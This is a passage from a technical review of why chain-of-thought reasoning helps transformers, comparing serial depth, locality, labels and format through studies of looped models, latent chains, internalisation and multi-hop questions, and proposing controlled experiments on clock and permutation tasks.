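| Addition | 34.0% | 80.9% | 88.7% | 99.5% |
| Subtraction | 84.8% | 66.0% | 15.4% | 99.5% |

The short scratchpad adds serial steps to both addition and subtraction, but it raised accuracy on addition by 55 points and lowered it on subtraction by 69. Lee and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had to unlearn the ordinary notation it knew from its earlier training. In their small models, which had no earlier training, writing answers backwards improved subtraction as well as addition. Unlearning doesn't explain why addition improved in GPT-3, but after fine-tuning on ordinary notation, Davinci was much less accurate at addition than at subtraction,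 so it may have had less accuracy to lose on addition.

The results in the last column are hard to explain by familiarity alone. The detailed scratchpad gave the best results on both tasks, even though GPT-3 had probably never seen its mixture of brackets, arrows and carry symbols, whereas ordinary sums are common in text. In Ada, the smallest version of GPT-3, it raised accuracy on addition from 0.3% to 99.8%.

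Training on direct answers doesn't always close the gap either. A small transformer trained from scratch only on direct answers has seen no other format that could be more familiar, but Lee and colleagues' models still didn't fully learn forward addition, and Zhou and colleagues' models couldn't fit parity. The language models that Xu and colleagues trained on direct answers to graph problems of six or more steps never did better than guessing.

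Unfamiliarity with direct answers is therefore a more serious concern for studies that only prompt a model than for those that train it to answer directly. Wei and colleagues reduced the problem by including examples of direct answers in the prompt, but these were few compared with the worked solutions in a model's training data. Unfamiliarity could explain part of the 43-point gain that Kurtulush found on problems counted as one step, where a shortage of layers is an unlikely cause.

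## Adding or removing serial steps without changing the text

Any change to what a model writes is likely to affect locality, labels and format as well as serial depth. Researchers can avoid this by leaving the text alone. They can give the network more serial computation before it answers, for instance by adding layers. If depth is the limit, its direct answers should improve. They can also keep the number of layers fixed and look for a better way to train the model. If it then learns to answer directly, depth was not the limit for problems of that size.

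One network that answers correctly in the training test is enough to prove that suitable weights exist. Success in the depth test is only suggestive, because extra layers also add parameters and affect training.

### Depth and the length of the list

In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) measured how many layers networks need as lists get longer. For each length, they looked for the smallest number of layers that got more than 90% of test lists right. They used the same three 60-item tasks as He and colleagues: the 60-hour clock, permutations of four objects with a clock, and even permutations of five objects. The models had the correct running result as a label at every position.

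On the two tasks where order matters, transformers needed more layers for longer lists. The depth explanation predicts this for permutations of five objects. But the task that combines permutations of four objects with a clock also needed more layers as the lists grew, even though a constant-depth circuit can handle it. (*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) also places permutations of three objects in TC0, and order matters there too.) Transformers may therefore need more layers for longer lists because training found a method that uses more layers than necessary.

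Their results for other architectures support the depth explanation more directly. A single-layer recurrent network, which takes one serial step per item without writing anything, learned all three tasks at every length they tried. S4 and Mamba, two "state-space" models, also carry a state from item to item, but their updates are simple enough for a constant-depth circuit to compute them all at once. These models needed more layers for longer lists, just as transformers did. All the networks had the same data, labels and format, so these can't explain the difference. *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) found the same pattern on even permutations of five objects. A model with a nonlinear recurrence needed only one or two layers, while the attention and linear baselines needed more as the lists grew.

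Recurrence doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of depth, because it may also make the task easier to learn. A recurrent network applies the same small update to every item, so it only has to learn how to combine one state with one item, rather than a method spread over many layers.

The measured minimum number of layers also depends on the training. *Implicit Language Models are RNNs* (2025) gives a minimum of 16 layers for 32 permutations of five objects. The line that Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to their models gives about 8 layers for 32 items, and He and colleagues' four-layer models could follow about 30. The tasks aren't identical, since the 16-layer figure includes odd permutations, but the wide range suggests that these numbers reflect the training recipes as much as the problem.

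### Looped transformers

A looped transformer gains depth without gaining parameters. It runs the same block of layers several times, and each time the vectors that leave the top of the block go back in at the bottom. A one-layer block looped twelve times has the depth of a twelve-layer network and the parameters of a one-layer network. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, trained such models to answer directly:

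| Task | One layer | One layer, looped | Separate layers, same depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 three-digit numbers | 0.0% | 99.6% (12 loops) | 100.0% |
| Following 32 hops through a string of letters | 49.0% | 99.5% (6 loops) | 99.6% |
| Arithmetic with chained definitions | 24.5% | 73.2% (8 loops) | 73.2% |

For each hop in the second task, the model finds the previous occurrence of the current letter and moves to the letter after it. Guessing would score 25% on this task and about 14% on the third.

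More serial computation raised accuracy on all three tasks without written steps, extra labels or extra parameters, as we would expect if one layer is too few. But six layers were enough for 32 hops, so a task can require far fewer serial steps than a person would write down. Saunshi and colleagues proved that looping a single layer about log₂ p times is enough for p hops. They also proved that a looped transformer can use m loops and m blank tokens to reproduce m written steps of another transformer. In theory, then, a model can do the serial computation of a chain of thought without writing words.

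Looping also changes the inductive bias, which is the tendency of training to prefer some solutions over others. A network that has to reuse the same layers is more likely to learn a step that it can repeat. Saunshi and colleagues found signs of this in language models of up to a billion parameters, which they trained on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text. The average scores, in percent, were:

| Model | Depth | Recalling facts | Mathematics word problems | Simple reasoning tasks |
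|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 12 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, looped twice | 24 | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 24 layers | 24 | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 24 layers with similar blocks | 24 | 12.5 | 36.4 | 57.2 |

The looped model did better on mathematics and reasoning than a 24-layer model with twice as many distinct layers. Both have a depth of 24, so depth can't account for the difference. The last row is for the 24-layer model trained with a penalty that pushed each block of four layers to resemble the next. The penalty raised its mathematics score by 7 points and its reasoning score by 10 without adding depth. Some of the gain from looping may therefore come from repetition itself.

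Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, compared looped and ordinary transformers of the same depth on a single task. The model reads the connections of a 16-node cycle in random order and must name the node that lies up to 15 hops from a starting point. The training labels never include the nodes in between. Both networks below have a depth of 32, and the table shows how many of five training runs learned every number of hops:

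| Learning rate | 4 layers, looped 8 times | 32 separate layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.0003 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

Depth mattered, since no model with a total depth of 8 or less learned the task at the highest learning rate. But every ordinary transformer failed at that rate, whether it had 2 layers or 32. The 32-layer network needed a smaller learning rate, so a researcher who tried only the highest one might wrongly conclude that 32 layers are too few. Adding a training loss at three intermediate layers let two of five runs succeed at the highest rate.

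The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the looped model also has a learned vector that marks each loop, and some of its weights start at zero.

Sesodia and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to find where in each network the intermediate nodes become readable. On four-hop questions, the nodes became readable a few layers apart in the looped model, which had the answer by layer 16. In the successful network with 32 separate layers, all three nodes and the answer became readable only between layers 26 and 30. The earlier layers may do useful work that the classifiers can't detect, but the number of layers in a network clearly isn't enough to predict how many steps it will spread a problem over.

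In three runs on a cycle of 32 nodes, the ordinary network never got past one hop. The looped model reached six hops in one run, one hop in another, and zero in the third. A depth of 32 is evidently enough for six hops, so the runs that failed at two hops didn't fail for lack of depth.

### Chains of hidden states

A model can also keep the serial steps of a chain of thought without the words. In Coconut, a method Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model feeds its last internal vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. Ten such steps before the answer give the same longest serial path as ten written tokens, but each step can pass on much more information.

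If serial depth were the only obstacle, training a model with hidden steps on questions and final answers should be enough. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-2, an early language model, on an enlarged version of GSM8K. The model with hidden steps did no better than one that answered directly, although the same network learned well from written steps. The training signal from the answer was much weaker at the later hidden steps than at the first.

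They then used a staged method, following Coconut. Training starts with written steps and gradually replaces them with hidden ones, starting from the beginning of the chain, while the remaining written steps still serve as labels. This recovered much of the lost accuracy. The model had extra serial steps in both experiments but could use them only with help from written solutions, so the extra steps weren't sufficient, though they may still be necessary.

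Many other hidden-chain methods depend on written solutions. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes several that train the model to produce vectors compressed from written steps, and it builds its own training targets similarly. *SIM-CoT* (2025) adds a label for each hidden step to stabilize training. When such a model does well, its performance comes from some mixture of serial computation and intermediate supervision.

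These methods are more informative about format. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) gave language models new tokens that had no meaning at first. During training, these tokens could draw on a written solution, but the answer could draw only on the question and the new tokens. The models then learned to produce the tokens from the question alone, and reinforcement learning improved them further. On MATH-500 and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the models matched ordinary chain of thought with up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens. A model therefore doesn't need familiar language when it answers, though it may need it in training. The shorter chain also has far fewer serial steps, so most of the passes in an ordinary chain of thought probably aren't needed for depth.

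### Removing the steps one at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, ran the training test with a method called stepwise internalisation. They first trained a model to write its steps, then kept training it while deleting tokens from the start of the chain, eight per pass through the training data, until only the question and the answer were left.

Their main task was multiplication, with all numbers written backwards. For 12 × 34, the model first learns to write 84 + 063 (48 + 360) and then 804 (408). In the next stage the 8 is missing, then the 4, and so on. They used GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers:

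| Digits in each number | Tokens in the written steps | Trained directly | Steps internalised | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 74 | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| 7 | 148 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 9 | 246 | 0% | 99% | 100% |

The fourth column shows that 12 layers were enough for these problems and that direct training had failed to find the right weights. The internalised model has the same 12 layers as the directly trained one, reads the same question and writes only the answer. Without that column, the results would look like good evidence for a depth limit, because direct accuracy collapses as the problems get longer and written steps restore it completely. For nine-digit numbers, those steps add 246 passes through the network.

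Both models get the same number of extra passes while writing the digits of the product, so these passes don't affect the comparison. The result is also less surprising than the length of the chain suggests. The 81 digit products in a nine-digit multiplication don't depend on one another. Multiplication is also in TC0, and no one has proved that it requires a chain of thought, so it is an easier test than composing permutations.

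### What goes wrong in multiplication

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) investigated why direct training fails. A network with only two layers learned to multiply four-digit numbers perfectly through internalisation. After direct training, the same network and a deeper one with 12 layers both got under 1% right.

The difficulty is in the middle of the product. Number the digits of the factors a and b from the right, starting at 0. For place k, the model needs the sum

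ĉₖ = (all products aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k) + the carry from place k − 1

The last digit of ĉₖ goes into the answer, and the remaining digits carry to the next place. For 12 × 34, the sums are 2 × 4 = 8, then 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, then 1 × 3 + 1 = 4. The answer is 408. With four-digit factors, the digit at place 3 depends on four products directly and on six more through the carry.

The directly trained model quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third lowest. It never learned the four in between. It got about 81% of digits right but almost no complete products. Its gradients came only from the digits it was getting wrong, yet those digits didn't improve.

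In the internalised model, the first layer computes products of digit pairs and stores them at different positions. The second layer collects the products needed for each digit of the answer. Two layers are enough because many of these operations run in parallel and few have to run in sequence.

Bai and colleagues then got direct training to work without any written steps. They added a loss that trains two attention heads in the second layer to predict ĉₖ at each digit of the answer. With this loss, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy. Like the prefix labels of Li and colleagues, the ĉₖ labels never become part of the model's input. Such labels were enough here, though they had not been enough for composing permutations.

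*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues instead that the distant dependencies come from writing the numbers in a single line. If the digit products are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, each step depends only on its neighbours, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. That model repeats a local step many times, so it doesn't show what a transformer can do in one pass. The result does suggest that the single-line layout makes multiplication harder to learn, which is compatible with the findings of Bai and colleagues.

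Direct training also fails less badly in some set-ups than in others. Deng and colleagues trained a pretrained model on 808,000 examples, and it answered 29% of four-digit problems correctly. Bai and colleagues trained a model from scratch on a tenth as many examples. Deng and colleagues also cite a model with 2 billion parameters that learned to answer 95% of four-digit and 90% of five-digit problems directly.

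### When internalisation fails

GPT-2 Small couldn't internalise all the steps for multiplying 11-digit numbers, and kept its accuracy above 70% only when it still wrote out some of them. A lack of layers is an unlikely reason for this failure, because Deng and colleagues mention that Ruoqi Shen and others had already trained the same 12-layer model to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits without intermediate steps. Shen and others did this by mixing shorter and longer problems, and their method is specific to arithmetic.

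Internalisation can fail even at problem lengths where it can also work. Of two nine-digit runs that differed only in random seed, one solved the task and the other failed. On seven-digit problems, removing 16 tokens at a time instead of 8 made training fail, and removing tokens from the end of the chain worked much worse than from the beginning. A researcher would therefore need many failed attempts before attributing the failure to the architecture.

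On the word problems of GSM8K, internalisation closed only part of the gap:

| Model | Trained directly | Steps internalised | Steps written out | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% | 61% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% | 67% |
| Phi-3, 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral, 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% | 43% |

The differences between models don't match their depths well, although the remaining gap could still reflect a depth limit. Phi-3 and Mistral both have 32 layers, yet Mistral closed a much larger share of its gap. GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, closed a larger share than either. Larger models also solve harder problems when they write their steps, and the steps for those problems may be harder to internalise.

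*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* proves that internalisation can work on a task that is provably hard to learn from final answers alone. The task is to compute the parity of k hidden bits in a string, and the written steps combine these bits in pairs, forming a tree. Training removes one level of the tree at a time, so 16 relevant bits take four stages rather than the fifteen needed to remove one step at a time. At each stage, one more layer learns to compute the results removed from the text. One update per stage is enough, and the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the length of the string.

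The proof makes several simplifications. It leaves blank positions where the steps used to be, so the model can still compute there, as it can with filler tokens. The attention pattern also has each position's level in the tree built in. Finally, the network has log₂ k layers, so its depth grows with the length of the problem, although a constant number of layers is enough to compute parity.

For inherently serial tasks, success at one length can't extend to all lengths. Unless TC0 equals NC1, a transformer that learned to compose 64 permutations of five objects without writing intermediate steps would still fail on long enough lists, however much training it received.

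### Questions with several hops

The direct-answer limits of deployed language models have moved as well. A two-hop question asks, for example, which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to recall 86 before it can find radon. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026) tested a range of models on such questions and required them to give the answer immediately:

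| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from runs with filler (the numbers from 1 to 300). Without it, Opus 4 got 17% and 5%, and Gemini got 46% and 18%. All models were at or near chance on four hops. Gemini's figures are less certain than the others because users can't switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt counted any response that showed reasoning as wrong, and estimated a slightly under 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

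In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts in this way. One of the test questions asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Leonhard Euler died. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both gave the right answer, 168, in all 128 attempts. A study in early 2023 might well have attributed the failures of the models then available to a limit of the architecture. The number of layers in these models isn't public, so some of the progress could come from greater depth. Progress also hasn't been steady, since Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 on the two-hop and three-hop questions.

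Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, so gaps in its knowledge can't explain its frequent failures when it had to combine them. Greenblatt also gave it tables with all the facts it might need for each hop. With the problem and tables repeated in the prompt, it answered every two-hop and three-hop problem correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Repetition adds positions but no serial depth, so the network has enough layers for at least three look-ups in a row when the prompt contains the facts. Recalling a fact from its weights may take more layers than finding it in a table, or the model may store some facts in layers that come too early for the later hops.

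How a model learned its facts also affects whether it can combine them without writing a step. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on invented facts. Without writing a step, the models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew. Both kinds of question have two hops and pass through the same number of layers. Greenblatt found a similar effect with real facts. Opus 4's two-hop accuracy rose from 31% to 52% when the questions used better-known facts, although Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%.

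## Experiments that separate the explanations

Filler tokens, prefix labels, new notation, extra layers and internalisation each isolate some of the changes that come with written steps. Most studies use one or two of these methods and choose their own tasks, so their results are hard to combine. A better experiment would apply all five methods to the same pair of tasks.

### Two tasks with the same symbols

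In both tasks, the model reads a list of symbols and an equals sign, and answers with one symbol. The symbols come from a set of 60, and each is a single token. A table gives the result of combining any two symbols, and the correct answer is the result of combining the whole list from left to right.

The tasks differ only in this table. The clock task adds numbers on a 60-hour clock (the cyclic group of order 60). The permutation task composes even permutations of five objects (the group A5). Both tasks come from *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* and the experiments of He and colleagues.

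The two tasks are equally local in several ways. In both, a written step has 3,600 possible cases, the final answer depends on every symbol in the list, and guessing is right 1.7% of the time. But the clock task is easy to compute in parallel, while composing long lists of permutations probably isn't.

The lists should be uniformly random. For random lists from A5, He and colleagues show that shallow circuits do no better than guessing once the lists are long enough, if TC0 is smaller than NC1. If nearly all the permutations in a list left the objects where they were, a shallow circuit could pick out the few that did not and combine those. Even permutations are also a better choice than all 120, because a shallow circuit can count the odd permutations in a list to determine whether the result is odd or even, which doubles its chance of guessing correctly.

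Suppose we use lists of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 symbols and networks with 4, 8, 12 and 16 layers. Every model also trains on shorter lists, including all 3,600 pairs, as in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*. We include these because He and colleagues found that models trained only on final answers stayed at chance on the clock task even with eight items. If a direct-answer model can't learn to add eight numbers, its failure isn't evidence about serial depth. Short lists also partly label the intermediate steps, so every condition has to include the same ones.

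### Nine conditions

1. Direct answer: the model writes only the answer, which is also its only label.
2. Filler: dots come between the list and the answer.
3. Prefix labels: the model predicts the running result at each symbol of the list, but never reads these results.
4. Written results: the model writes every running result and can read it back.
5. Hidden results: the same tokens appear in the same places, but later positions can't attend to them.
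6. Every k-th result: the model writes only every second, fourth or eighth running result.
7. New notation: the model writes its results in a second set of 60 symbols, each standing for one of the first set.
8. Looped layers: the network runs the same four layers four times, with prefix labels.
9. Internalisation: a four-layer model first writes every result, then trains with fewer and fewer until it answers directly.

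The next table shows which of the five changes each condition includes, compared with a direct answer.

| Condition | More serial steps | More positions | Smaller steps | More labels | Format of written results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | No | No | No | No | No |
| Filler | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Prefix labels | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Written results | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
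| Hidden results | No | Yes | No | Yes | Present but unreadable |
| Every k-th result | Fewer | Fewer | Partly | Fewer | Yes |
| New notation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Altered |
| Looped layers | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Internalisation | In training only | In training only | In training only | In training only | In training only |

Some combinations can be skipped. Running all nine conditions with a four-layer network, but only prefix labels with the three deeper networks, takes 120 settings, or 600 training runs with five random seeds per setting.

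### Hiding the written results

The hidden condition is easy to get wrong, because blocking attention to earlier results doesn't hide the latest one. In an ordinary chain of thought, the model predicts each running result at the position that takes the previous result as input, so it only has to fetch the next symbol from the list and combine it with that result.

One solution is to put a neutral marker immediately before each result and have the model predict the result at the marker. In the written condition, later markers can attend to the results. In the hidden condition, they can attend only to the list and to one another, so the longest path to the answer is again L layers. The filler condition uses the same layout but replaces the results with hidden dots.

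The filler, hidden-results and readable-results conditions have the same number of tokens. Hidden results differ from filler only by the addition of labels. Making the results readable lets the model build on what it has written, which gives it more serial steps and makes each step smaller. It also gives later markers more positions to draw on. Running a version with twice as many markers can show whether the extra positions matter.

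Erasing a trained model's chain is not a substitute for this control, because a model that could always read its intermediate results during training did not need to learn another method. That is why the chain-trained models of He and colleagues failed without their chains, even on the clock.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a four-layer network fails to compose 64 permutations directly but succeeds when it writes every result. For each explanation, the table shows whether the network should succeed in the other conditions if that explanation alone accounted for the gain. The last row is about the clock task.

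| Condition | Serial steps | Positions | Smaller steps | Labels | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Prefix labels | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Hidden results | No | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Every second result | Yes | Probably | Less well | Probably | Yes |
| New notation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not |
| Looped layers | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
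| Internalisation | No | No | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| Direct answer, clock | Yes | Unclear | Depends on the measure | No | No |

No single row identifies the cause. Looped layers, for instance, should succeed if either serial steps or labels are the cause, so it is useful to compare them with prefix labels alone. The columns for serial steps and smaller steps are also very similar, differing clearly only for looped layers and internalisation, and somewhat for every second result and the clock.

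Several causes may each contribute part of a gain, so results will often fall between success and failure. Because a success proves more than a failure, researchers should report the best run and the number of attempts as well as the average.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The following accuracies are invented. Each is the best of five runs with a four-layer network on lists of 64 symbols.

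| Condition | Clock | Permutations |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 98% | 2% |
| Filler | 98% | 2% |
| Prefix labels | 100% | 4% |
| Written results | 100% | 99% |
| Hidden results | 100% | 4% |
| Every second result | 100% | 97% |
| New notation | 100% | 99% |
| Looped layers | 100% | 92% |
| Internalisation | 100% | 3% |

The clock column shows that this training method can teach a four-layer network to answer directly when the answer depends on all 64 symbols. On permutations, writing the results adds 97 points. Hidden results, which have the same labels and nearly the same positions, add only 2. The other 95 points depend on the model being able to read its results, so the cause must be more serial steps, smaller steps or both. New notation makes no difference, which is evidence against the format explanation.

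Suppose we now consider serial steps and smaller steps equally likely. We might give success with every second result a probability of 0.9 if serial steps are the cause and 0.3 if smaller steps are. For success with looped layers, we might say 0.8 and 0.3. If the two results are independent given the cause, the probability that serial steps are the cause is

(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.89

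The failure of internalisation also supports the serial-depth explanation, but five failed runs are weak evidence. The results would mean that a four-layer network probably has too few serial steps to compose 64 permutations directly, but this conclusion wouldn't apply to other sequence lengths or network depths.

Two changes to the invented numbers would change the conclusion. If internalisation had reached 95% on permutations, four layers would be enough for 64 permutations, and the depth explanation would be false at this length regardless of the other rows. If models that wrote every second result had failed, we might assign that outcome probabilities of 0.1 and 0.7 instead of 0.9 and 0.3, and the same calculation would give 0.28.

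The experiments of He and colleagues don't single out one explanation. The results with prefix labels fit a depth limit, but models that wrote every second result failed, which suggests that step size matters, and final-answer training failed on the clock, which suggests that labels matter too. They didn't test looped layers, internalisation or results hidden during training.

### Why serial depth and locality are hard to separate

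A running result that covers the first 40 of 64 symbols shortens the remaining computation and reduces the number of symbols it depends on. Every useful written result does both, so experiments can't separate the two benefits by varying what the model writes. They have to vary something else, such as the task or the number of layers.

If locality means sensitivity, it cannot explain why a model learns to answer directly on the clock but not on permutations, since both answers depend on every symbol. But the tasks differ in globality degree, a measure that Abbe and colleagues proposed. On the clock, the answer depends only on how many times each symbol occurs. For long lists of permutations, these counts give almost no information about the answer, because order matters. An explanation based on globality therefore also predicts that the clock will be easier to learn.

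A third task with 60 symbols, which combines permutations of four objects with a clock, can help separate the explanations because order matters but the task doesn't require growing depth. If models answered directly on this task but not on A5, the case for a depth limit would be much stronger. The four-layer models of He and colleagues did badly on both, so it is harder to attribute their failure on A5 to the lack of a shallow solution.

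The number of layers needed at each list length also helps separate the explanations. If the network combines permutations in pairs, each doubling of the list should require roughly the same number of additional layers. For example, with invented numbers, models with 4, 8, 12 and 16 layers might handle 16, 32, 64 and 128 permutations, while four layers are enough for the clock at every length. Explanations based on sensitivity or globality don't predict this regular increase.

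However, this pattern isn't conclusive, because in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* longer lists needed more layers on the third task too. *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* (2026) used a task in which elements of A5 rotate a point on a sphere, and the model predicts where the point ends up after each rotation. More layers reduced the error, but the results of deep transformers varied between training runs, so each depth needs its own choice of learning rate and several runs.

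If the model writes only every k-th result, the required depth and the step size change by different amounts. Going from k = 1 to k = 2 requires little extra depth but creates 60 times as many cases, so a failure at k = 2 would suggest that step size, rather than depth, is the problem.

A fair test also has to allow for the larger number of cases. He and colleagues trained on lists of 32 for 6,000 updates of 256 lists each. On average, a model that writes every result sees each case about 13,000 times, while one that writes every second result sees each only a little over 100 times. Training longer at k = 2, or increasing k gradually from 1, would show whether the failure persists.

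The effects of labels and smaller steps are also hard to separate. We could let a model read the correct running results but give it a label only for the last one. It would then learn to take the last step but get no training in writing the earlier results. Prefix labels have the opposite problem, because they supply all the labels but leave most of them hard to predict.

### Models that cannot be retrained

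Researchers who want to know why a particular language model benefits from chain of thought can change the text it reads, even if they can't train it or change its layers.

The first requirement is a task that the model sometimes gets right without a written chain of thought. Neither of the tasks that He and colleagues used met this requirement for the Qwen3 models they tested. The researchers had expected removing the chain to matter little on the clock task. But with its chain, the largest model did about as well on four clock items (60%) as on four permutations, and was apparently working through both tasks step by step. When direct answers are near chance on both tasks, comparing them is of no use. Lists of two or three items or a smaller table would be a better starting point.

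They also had the models count marked items in a text, which is easy to do in parallel. Replacing the chain with filler lowered the largest model's score by 2 points in the shortest version and 80 points in the longest. The gain from a chain of thought can therefore grow with the length of the problem even on a task that isn't serial.

Filler should have as many tokens as the chain it replaces. Brauer and colleagues note that a number in a counting sequence can take two tokens where a dot takes one, so 100 numbers and 100 dots are not the same length. They also put filler into the solved examples in the prompt, so the format wasn't new to the model when it reached the question.

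The group tasks suit experiments that edit intermediate values, because any wrong running result leads to a specific wrong answer. For example, adding 17, 25, 40 and 8 on the 60-hour clock gives running results of 17, 42, 22 and 30. If the 42 is replaced with 50 and the model continues from the edited value, it gets 50 + 40 = 90, which is 30 on the clock, and then 38. An answer of 38 is strong evidence that the model used the edit, since a random answer would be 38 only one time in 60. An answer of 30 means that the model did not use the edit or corrected it, and any other answer suggests that the edit disrupted the computation.

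Truncation can measure how much a model can do in one pass. We give the model a list of 16 items with the correct running results for the first 12 and require the final answer immediately, so it has to combine the last result with the four remaining items. Moving the cut changes the number of remaining items while the question stays the same. If the model has a depth limit, accuracy on permutations should fall as the remaining part gets longer, and accuracy on the clock should fall much less. But the change in format could also lower accuracy, because the model is rarely given a chain that stops in the middle. Cutting the chain early and asking for the next running result instead of the final answer would show how much of the loss comes from the interruption.

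Retraining can separate depth from locality better than any of these edits can. Comparing models with different numbers of layers doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because the models usually also differ in width and training data.

### Truncated and altered chains

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) truncated the stated reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model, or inserted mistakes into it, to test whether the reasoning affected the model's answers. They sampled 100 chains of thought, averaging four sentences each, for every question in eight multiple-choice tests.

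In the truncation test, each chain was cut off after every sentence, and the model had to answer from what remained. In the mistake test, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The correct chain multiplies the two and gets 7.2%. When the second model changed 24% to 20%, the original model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The answer changed, but the multiple-choice format makes it hard to tell exactly how the model used the error.

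The scores below combine the results from all the places where a chain was cut or altered. A score of 0 means that the answer never changed, and 1 means that it always did.

| Test | Truncation | Mistakes | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
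| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

How much the model's answers depended on the chain was only weakly related to how much the chain improved accuracy. The model relied on the chain more on LogiQA than on any other benchmark except AQuA, but the chain raised its LogiQA accuracy by only one point. On HellaSwag, the chain affected answers about as much as on MMLU, but lowered accuracy on average. These experiments can show that a model uses what it wrote, but it might also have been able to compute the same result internally. Finding that the model gives the same correct answer without a chain is better evidence about depth, because it shows that the model didn't need written steps for that question.

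Lanham and colleagues also found that on most tests, larger models relied less on their written reasoning. Larger models may be able to do more of the computation in one pass, but they usually have both more layers and more parameters.

He and colleagues ran a more recent version of these tests, without inserted mistakes, on models trained to write long chains of thought. They cut the chains of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and checked whether the remaining part already contained the answer:

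| Part of the chain kept | Accuracy | Answer already in the kept part |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

Accuracy stays slightly below the share of chains that already contain the answer, so the model seems to have read most of its correct answers from the chain and completed few solutions internally. Accuracy of 60% with the last quarter of the work remaining is therefore weak evidence that the model can finish that share of problems in one pass.

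They also shuffled the chains. Reordering whole sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points on any model or benchmark, because the sentence that states the answer stayed intact. Shuffling individual tokens lowered accuracy about as much as removing the chain, although the answer still appeared in at least a third of the shuffled chains.

A drop in accuracy after shuffling the chain is hard to interpret. Two models that He and colleagues built by hand write identical chains for the permutation task, each ending with many copies of the answer. One model answers with the most frequent symbol and is still 100% accurate after shuffling. The other first checks that the chain is in the proper order, and its accuracy falls to chance if it isn't. The same chain can therefore seem essential or robust depending on how the model uses it. High accuracy after an edit shows that the remaining text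 and one forward pass were enough to produce the answer, but low accuracy may only mean that the model can't handle an unusual chain.

Copying the stored vectors from another problem is the equivalent, for filler, of editing a written value. Brauer and colleagues did this with systems of equations and with questions that add the same number to different remembered facts. On the addition questions, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the candidates for the next token, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

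### Errors that spoil these comparisons

- Scoring only the last step with correct steps supplied. If each of 64 written steps is 99% accurate when the earlier ones are correct, this method gives a score of 99%. A model that reads its own steps gets the whole chain right only 53% of the time (0.99^64). Requiring every step to be correct, as Li and colleagues did, avoids this problem. It is better still to let the model write the chain itself and to score its final answer.

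- Unequal tuning. In the 3SUM experiment, Pfau and colleagues not only trained the direct models for longer but also gave them ten times the weight decay and a stricter limit on the size of updates, because training was unstable otherwise. These choices were meant to help the direct models, but without a search we can't tell whether other settings would have closed the gap. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026), a study of state-space models on similar group tasks, tried 27 combinations of state size, learning rate and learning-rate schedule. Each condition should get the same search.

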